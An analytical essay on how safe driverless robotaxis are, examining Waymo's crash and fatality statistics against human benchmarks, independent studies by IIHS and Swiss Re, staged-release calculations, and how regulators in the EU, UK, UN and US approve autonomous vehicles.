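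Waymo's crash figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was legally parked, because police databases do not count human-driven vehicles in these cases either. The rule is consistent, but it can omit a kind of harm that AVs may cause more often than people do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a car that a routing error sent onto a San Francisco freeway in October 2025, where it was not qualified to drive. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell over 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count even if it had happened on a city street. Waymo responds to worries about stopped cars by saying that its figures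 include every crash into one, which is true, but this does not cover collisions between other vehicles.

### Adjusting for where the cars drive

Waymo bases the human benchmark on police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. For crashes with any reported injury, it raises the human rate to account for the 32% missing from police records. It doesn't do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

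The next step adjusts for location within each area. Waymo divides the map into small cells, works out the human crash rate in each, and averages those rates, weighted by how much its own cars drove in each cell. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If an AV fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.4, the rate human drivers would have if they drove the same routes. Comparing the fleet with the 2.8 average would make it look worse than it is.

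To compute a confidence interval for the reduction, Waymo treats its own crashes as a share of all crashes, human and automated. If p is that share, m the fleet's mileage and M the human mileage, then

Waymo's rate / human rate = [p / (1 − p)] × (M / m)

The analyst finds an exact binomial interval for p and converts both ends with this formula. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so random variation in their crash count adds little uncertainty, and the interval is almost the same as a Poisson interval for Waymo's count alone. For three crashes, the 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, this is a reduction of 85% to 99%.

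Results for individual cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury-or-worse crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

### Studies by others

A peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Waymo's own researchers used the same methods to cover the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the latest figure of 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. Waymo told Claims Journal that the new results confirmed the earlier study (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

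The IIHS researchers read the descriptions of 736 AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Only 22% met that standard. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 81% below. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), bases the 68% on 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles and gives a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

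The injury figure leaves out seven Waymo crashes with injuries of unknown severity. Adding them, along with the human crashes of unknown severity, would lower the reduction to about 75%. The choice of which crashes to include was subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo.

IIHS did not adjust for location within each urban area, so its human injury rates can be used to check Waymo's benchmarks. The IIHS rates in the next table include the same adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. All rates are per million miles.

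| Area | Human rate from IIHS data | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.99 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 2.11 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The two sources give similar rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times the IIHS rate. Some of that gap is surely real, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while most of Waymo's driving has been on dense city streets. Still, a large part of the San Francisco result depends on the adjustment. With the IIHS rates, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across these four areas would be about 68% instead of 82%.

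The result for serious injuries is less sensitive to the San Francisco benchmark. The city accounts for about 33 of the 58 expected crashes. If Waymo's benchmark there were 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 35, and the actual total of three would still be 91% lower.

Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence, though they don't measure deaths. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, reductions of 88% and 92%. Against human-driven vehicles of the latest generation, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which answers the objection that Waymo's advantage comes mainly from having new cars. Claims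 also reflect who was liable, which crash counts do not. But with only two bodily-injury claims, the 95% Poisson interval for the 92% reduction extends down to about 71%.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports on AVs through December 2024. At least two people have since died in crashes involving driverless Waymos in the five areas where the company publishes its mileage.

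The first death was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Waymo's report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo had stopped in a queue of traffic with another car behind it. An SUV going at extreme speed hit that car, which struck the Waymo. The SUV then hit the Waymo as well and pushed it into another car. A person in one of the other vehicles and an animal died at the scene.

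The second death was in Tempe, near Phoenix, in the early hours of 14 September 2025. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, where a passing car struck them and drove off. Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025) reports that Waymo said the two impacts were less than a second apart, and that police were looking for the driver who fled.

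Both fatal crashes meet Waymo's definition of a serious-injury-or-worse crash. The company's city figures imply three such crashes, one in the Phoenix area and two in San Francisco, and the two fatal ones are probably among them. If they are, and no police reports are missing, at most one other fatal crash can have occurred on those streets by June 2026.

Another death came after the period these figures cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died after a car hit him in Dallas in August 2026 and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not among the five areas, so a fair total would have to add both the death and the miles driven there.

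Each of the three crashes was started by another vehicle. They count towards Waymo's rate of involvement in fatal crashes because the human benchmark includes such crashes too, but they are not evidence that Waymo's software drives dangerously.

### Is the difference in deaths significant yet?

Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, almost as many as the zero-failure test requires when the benchmark is the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet has had fatal crashes, so it fails that test. However, a count of fatal crashes involving a Waymo should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, not with deaths per mile.

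Waymo says it has published such a benchmark but has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. IIHS data can be used to check this. In the Waymo areas that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.21 involvements per 100 million miles, above the national rate of 1.69.

At the local rate, human drivers would have about 6.0 involvements in 271.3 million miles. Waymo has had two, or 67% fewer. If Waymo's true rate equalled the human rate, it would have two or fewer involvements 6.3% of the time, so the result narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. The exact 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6.30/2.713, or 2.32 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 2.21. Waymo is right that it cannot yet claim a significant difference.

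How soon the fleet can show a lower fatality rate than human drivers depends on its mileage and on further deaths. The fleet drove about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, or 17 million a month, and the next table assumes that this pace continues. The upper bounds given so far use the one-sided test. Waymo reports two-sided 95% intervals, which require more evidence for the same claim.

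| Total fatal crashes | Miles needed, one-sided | Date | Miles needed, two-sided | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 286 million | July 2026 | 328 million | October 2026 |
| 3 | 352 million | November 2026 | 398 million | February 2027 |
| 4 | 415 million | March 2027 | 464 million | June 2027 |

Without another fatal crash in the five areas, the fleet has probably passed both thresholds in the first row by December 2026. With a third fatal crash, it would be near the one-sided threshold. At its observed rate, the fleet would have a fatal crash about every eight months, and each one would delay reaching the thresholds by roughly four months.

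These dates depend on the benchmark. IIHS weighted its rate of 2.21 by where people drive rather than where Waymo drives. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in its study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. People are less likely to die at such speeds, which suggests that the rate is too high for Waymo's routes, but dense city streets also have more crashes per mile. If the benchmark were the national rate of 1.69, a two-sided test would require 428 million miles with two fatal crashes or 519 million with three. That would move the date to between April and September 2027.

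Waymo updates its figures every quarter, and testing for significance at each update would raise the chance of a false positive. The company says it will compare deaths only after a power analysis indicates that a difference may be detectable. This is a sensible safeguard if Waymo also fixes the date and method of the comparison in advance.

### From serious injuries to deaths

Waymo's strongest indirect evidence about deaths is its 95% reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or death. If these crashes were as likely to be fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, Waymo would also have 95% fewer fatal crashes.

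Human drivers have about 2.21 fatal involvements per 100 million miles on the IIHS figures and 21.4 serious-injury-or-worse involvements on Waymo's benchmark. Roughly 10% of the serious crashes are therefore fatal, although the two rates cover somewhat different streets. At that share, Waymo's three serious crashes would include 0.3 fatal ones on average, but two were fatal. If each serious crash had a 10% chance of being fatal, two or more of the three would be fatal only about 3% of the time.

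Three crashes are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the discrepancy has a plausible explanation. An attentive vehicle that keeps to the speed limit can avoid many ordinary collisions at intersections, but it can do little about an SUV that hits a queue of stopped cars at extreme speed. As the avoidable crashes disappear, those that remain may be deadlier on average. Waymo's record by type of crash fits this explanation. The fleet had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, and both deaths by June 2026 occurred after a vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

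The reduction in deaths is therefore likely to be smaller than 95%. The direct estimate is 67% fewer fatal crashes, with a 95% interval from 96% fewer to 21% more. A real reduction is much more likely given the evidence on both deaths and injuries than given deaths alone, but there is no good way to estimate its exact size.

Every fatal crash is also a serious-injury-or-worse crash, so an upper bound on the serious crash rate is also an upper bound on the fatal crash rate, without any assumption about the ratio. With three serious crashes, the one-sided bound is 2.86 per 100 million miles. If no more serious crashes occurred, the bound would fall below the human fatal rate of 2.21 at 352 million miles.

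### What could break the inference

A rare software failure that hardly shows in the injury count would cancel Waymo's apparent advantage in deaths if it caused 1.47 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 68 million. If such a fault had been present throughout, it would have caused about four fatal crashes on average by June 2026, with only a 2% chance of causing none. The record is therefore evidence against a fault of that size on the streets where Waymo has driven, but not against a new one.

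Recent failures show how a fault can affect many cars at once. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Two months earlier, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways. This seemed to cause several crashes, according to Understanding AI.

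A more basic gap is that Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still limited. In the IIHS areas, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes were on interstates and freeways. Speeds are higher there, and a mistake that dents a bumper in the city could be fatal, so a low rate of serious injuries at 25 miles per hour is weak evidence about the rate at 65.

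Empty vehicles also make the comparison harder. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS crash sample were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving cars with passengers. If the crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as those of occupied cars, there would have been about 39% more injury crashes, and the 81% reduction IIHS found would shrink to roughly 74%.

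Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, so empty cars cannot explain most of the advantage. This reply is convincing for injuries in general but harder to judge for deaths, because both fatal crashes by June 2026 involved empty Waymos and nobody can know whether a passenger would also have died. Empty cars still improve safety as long as robotaxis do not add much traffic.

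Waymo pools data from all its software versions, which can hide a recent decline in safety. The company argues that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. The first half of 2026 accounts for about 37% of the total, but those 100 million miles are too few to show on their own that the newest versions have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, even with no deaths. Jang, taking an insurer's approach, treats every release as a sudden change in risk.

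New cities raise the same difficulty. Jang's model estimates each city's crash rate partly from its own record and partly from those of other cities. With data on 648 Waymo crashes in four urban areas, the model gives a city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46%. Teoh and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo doesn't yet operate. Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so for years a single city's record will provide almost no information about the fatality rate there.

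Another criticism is that the evidence depends heavily on Waymo, which supplies the mileage and writes the crash descriptions. Understanding AI examined 78 serious crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Only four of the cases in which someone hit or was hit by a Waymo seemed to involve mixed or unclear fault. These findings are consistent with Waymo's claims, but the review relied largely on Waymo's descriptions. Waymo publishes each crash's identifying number and the fleet's mileage by map cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, though they cannot check the mileage.

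IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports by hand before they could start counting. They want NHTSA to require every operator to report its monthly mileage, separated by location and by whether a driver was supervising.

### What other operators publish

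Only Waymo currently provides its driverless mileage in enough detail for such studies. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes in the IIHS sample that a person would probably have reported to the police, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from that number. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries, some with a test driver or operator on board.

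Tesla discloses less about its crashes. It reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But it removes nearly all important details from its reports, including the description of what happened. Without a figure for driverless mileage, the absence of reported injury crashes could mean safe driving or very little driving.

Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about AV crashes. If Apollo Go had no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 2.5 per 100 million miles. Outsiders cannot establish whether it had none, and its rate should be compared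 with that of drivers in Chinese cities, not American ones.

Supervised miles cannot fill these gaps, however many are driven, because they measure the combined performance of the software and its human supervisor. Suppose the software alone would cause a fatal crash every 20 million miles, and the supervisor prevents 19 out of 20 of those crashes. The supervised fleet would have one fatal crash per 400 million miles, far better than the human average of one per 91 million. Without the supervisor, the software's fatal crash rate would be more than four times the human average.

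Supervision can also fail. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe. In January 2026, a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep with a hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. Software can therefore look safer or more dangerous in supervised driving than it would be alone.

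## Approving vehicles before the miles have been driven

Waymo could collect its 271 million driverless miles only because regulators had already let its cars carry passengers without a driver. Every developer has to release its vehicle to collect the miles that would demonstrate a low fatality rate, because supervised miles cannot replace driverless ones. Someone therefore has to approve the first driverless cars on weaker evidence than a count of deaths.

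### Releasing a fleet in stages

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate the chance that a fleet will get through its next period of driving without its software causing an accident. If that chance is high enough, the fleet may drive for that period. If the software causes no accident, the longer record supports a larger fleet or a longer period.

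The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability P that the software never causes a serious accident, and the remaining 1 − P goes to some accident rate x. After T miles without an accident, the chance of driving another kT miles without one is

R = [P + (1 − P) × e^(−x(1+k)T)] / [P + (1 − P) × e^(−xT)]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that makes R lowest. A very dangerous car would probably have crashed already and a nearly safe one will probably keep going, so the worst value lies in between. The lowest R depends only on P and k. When P = 90% and k = 3, the lowest R is 95%, so an assessor who is 90% sure of the software and accepts a 5% risk can let the fleet drive another three times the distance it has already covered. At the same risk, an assessor who is 82% sure can allow only as many further miles as the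 fleet has already driven, and one who is 50% sure can allow only a fifth as many.

In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 80% sure and accepts a 10% risk, which again gives a k of about 3. One test car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months support about three times as many more, or 39, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

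We can't realistically expect a robotaxi never to cause a fatal crash, so Bishop and colleagues also allow a belief that the fatal crash rate is at most some small value ε. In miles, this multiplies R by e^(−εkT), the probability that a car with a rate of ε has no fatal crash in the next period.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a robotaxi's software causes at most 0.11 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a tenth of the US rate for all fatal crashes in 2024. The regulator wants the chance of such a crash to stay below 5% in every quarter. Each car drives 12,500 miles a quarter, and the developer has already completed 1 million miles with 80 cars. If no fatal crash occurs, the fleet can grow as follows:

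| Quarter | Miles already driven | Most miles allowed | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 2.7 million | 220 cars |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 8.0 million | 640 cars |
| 3 | 11.7 million | 16.4 million | 1,310 cars |
| 4 | 28.1 million | 24.6 million | 1,970 cars |
| 5 | 52.7 million | 30.5 million | 2,440 cars |

The fleet nearly triples twice and then grows more slowly, because even a car that meets its target will eventually have a fatal crash. The limit never exceeds 46.6 million miles a quarter, or about 3,730 cars, however good the record becomes. For a fleet known to match the human rate of 1.10 exactly, the limit would be 373 cars.

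The 5% limit applies to each quarter separately, so the chance of at least one fatal crash over the whole 83 million miles could be as high as 18%. In the first million miles, the risk could be about 10%, twice the limit, because the assessor has no earlier record to rely on, only a 90% belief. A safety driver could reduce that risk but would also weaken the evidence.

Staging is much better at limiting the damage from a very bad car than at detecting a moderately bad one. The regulator would probably detect a car that causes a fatal crash every 10 million miles within the first three quarters. A car with twice the human rate has a 54% chance of completing those quarters without a fatal crash, and the regulator would then let the fleet grow to nearly 2,000 cars.

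A growing fleet also uses up the permitted miles faster. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, so it quadruples when the time doubles. With k = 3, a year of safe driving then supports one more year instead of three. Speeding up production shortens this further. With k = 5, five years of steady production support another 7.2 years, but opening a second, identical factory at that point cuts this to 5.8.

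In the simplest version of Bishop and colleagues' method, a single accident destroys all confidence. They think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong alarm signal, but not for a large fleet, where accidents are bound to happen. Like the constant-rate test, the calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change.

### What regulators require

The staged calculation requires a justified belief about the vehicle's safety before the first driverless mile, and regulators increasingly want developers to support that belief with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use, based on several kinds of evidence, such as simulation, track tests, supervised driving and design analysis. None of the main rules in the EU, the UK or the US requires developers to drive enough miles to demonstrate a fatality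 rate before release.

The EU comes closest to a numerical target. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. To convert it into deaths per mile, one divides by the average speed:

| Average speed | Deaths per 100 million miles | Zero-failure test at 95% confidence |
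|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.50 | 600 million miles |
| 30 mph | 0.33 | 900 million miles |
| 60 mph | 0.17 | 1.8 billion miles |

At 30 miles per hour, the criterion is less than a third of the US human rate of 1.10. Each test in the table takes 30 million hours. The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles has capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. If 1,500 vehicles drove 12 hours a day, they would need 4.6 years to accumulate those hours, and all of that driving would take place after approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the cap, first for cars that park themselves, but does not change the footnote.

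The footnote is not binding. Its wording is that the figure "could be considered", and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations. In its guidance, the JRC, the Commission's research centre, confirms that the regulation prescribes no particular measure. It suggests estimating the remaining risk by weighting simulated scenarios by how often they occur, by replaying recorded drives with the new software, or by breaking a failure down into several smaller failures that must all happen at once. The last method works only if the smaller failures are independent. The JRC recommends combining any such estimate with qualitative arguments, so in practice the EU's figure is one part of a safety case.

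After approval, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the vehicle performs as predicted in the earlier assessment. One year of data on deaths will seldom be enough to tell whether it does. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles that exactly met the indicative rate would have a 52% chance of a year without a death, and a fleet of the same size with three times that rate would still have a 14% chance.

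The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that relying on old national averages for mixed types of vehicle could let a new service make roads more dangerous. It wants manufacturers to use recent local data and aim for better safety than today's. That seems right especially for parking, because cars move slowly in car parks and would easily meet a standard based on the average death rate on public roads.

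In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving, a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a global technical regulation that also covers countries with other systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of the global text as relying on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes both drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks. The type-approval regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

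The UN standard is that automated vehicles be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for the same standard. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, and harder to express as a number because nobody knows the fatality rate of careful drivers. If that rate were half the 2025 US average, a zero-failure test would take 545 million miles instead of 272 million.

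In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposes that each manufacturer explain how it applies the UN standard. A manufacturer could judge the vehicle's behaviour directly or compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, as Waymo did in simulated conflicts with its model of an attentive driver. This approach is practical, but two manufacturers could meet the same legal standard with quite different reference drivers.

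US federal law does not require this kind of approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a proposal to allow vehicles without a brake pedal if humans will never drive them. These vehicles would still have to stop within the required distance, but NHTSA considers it "an independent question" whether the software brakes at the right moment.

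A vehicle without manual controls may need an exemption from some of these standards. To grant one that allows paid rides, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Zoox had applied for this kind of exemption and was still waiting for a decision in June 2026. The same month, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for AVs. Companies had said few of them would join it, and safety groups considered it too weak. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for AVs. The United States also voted for the UN's global text, but according to Covington, the text has no legal force there unless NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

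NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update may include a chapter on safety cases, and the agency will take comments until 31 July 2027. For now, federal oversight happens mainly after vehicles are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into the AV company Avride after crashes in Texas.

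California controls release more directly. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer the service to the public. The draft rules that its DMV published in April 2025 set a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles and called for a safety case. Human drivers average one death per 90 million miles or so, about 1,800 times that minimum, so 50,000 miles of testing can expose frequent faults but can't provide a useful estimate of the fatality rate.

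### The dispute over waiting

If no one can prove a low fatality rate before release, regulators have to decide how much safety to demand without that proof. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled releasing AVs once they are 10% safer than the average human driver versus waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how quickly the cars improved and how widely people used them. In their model, early release saved more lives in nearly all cases over the short term and in all cases over the long term, when it sometimes saved hundreds of thousands more.

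The more miles that slightly safer cars take over from human drivers, the more deaths they prevent, so delaying their approval means more people die. If developers also need real traffic to find rare faults, the delay holds back much safer cars as well.

The model assumes the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, which a regulator cannot know in advance. By RAND's own formula, showing a 10% improvement over the 2025 human rate with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles. A car that its developer believes is 10% safer could easily be 10% more dangerous, and releasing it widely would then increase deaths.

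Supporters of early release can argue that waiting also risks lives. Suppose a car has either half the human fatality rate or twice that rate. Over 100 million miles, the safer car saves 0.55 lives and the more dangerous one leads to 1.10 additional deaths, so release saves lives on average if the chance that the car is the safer one exceeds two thirds. That is far less certainty than is required by a 95% test. But the developer who supplies most of the evidence for that probability also profits from the release.

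The number of lives that early approval could save depends heavily on fleet size. At Waymo's pace of 17 million miles a month, a fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers would save about one life every four and a half years. The large savings in the RAND model must come from much bigger fleets, so a cautious start would directly cause few additional deaths, though it may slow learning.

Keeping the limit on fatal crashes would eventually block the large fleets that could save the most lives. In the staged example, the limit stops growth at about 3,730 cars even if their software causes fatal crashes at only a tenth of the human rate. At some point the rule has to change from keeping the chance of any fatal crash low to comparing the fleet's rate with the human one. By then the fleet should have driven enough miles to make the comparison meaningful.

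A second objection is that a fall in total deaths can hide an increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who do not choose to share the road with a new kind of car. Of every 100 people who die on urban roads in the US, about 31 are outside a vehicle. An AV that cut the other 69 deaths to 48 but raised the 31 to 42 would be 10% safer overall and 35% more dangerous to people outside it. The usual reply, that human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without their consent, is true but does not justify raising those risks. Regulators could demand separate evidence for people outside the vehicle, and the EU regulation already requires that protecting them not come second to protecting passengers. Separate evidence would take more miles, because each group has fewer deaths.

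A loss of public trust could reverse the result of the RAND model. The JRC notes that society is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and Bishop and colleagues mention manufacturers' fear that an early accident could put the public off a new model. Suppose AVs drive 100 billion miles a year, about 3% of US traffic. Releasing them three years early, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, would save about 330 lives. If a scandal then took them off the road for five months when they would have been 75% safer, the suspension would lead to about 340 additional deaths.

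Defenders of early release reply that trust also comes from experience, and that people who never see driverless cars have little reason to accept them. Both effects are plausible, and the arithmetic does not show which is larger. But a fairly short backlash could cancel the gains from releasing cars that are only slightly safer. The gains are harder to cancel if the car is already 75% safer. Releasing that car three years early would save about 2,500 lives, and a suspension at the same level of safety would have to last three years to cancel that gain.
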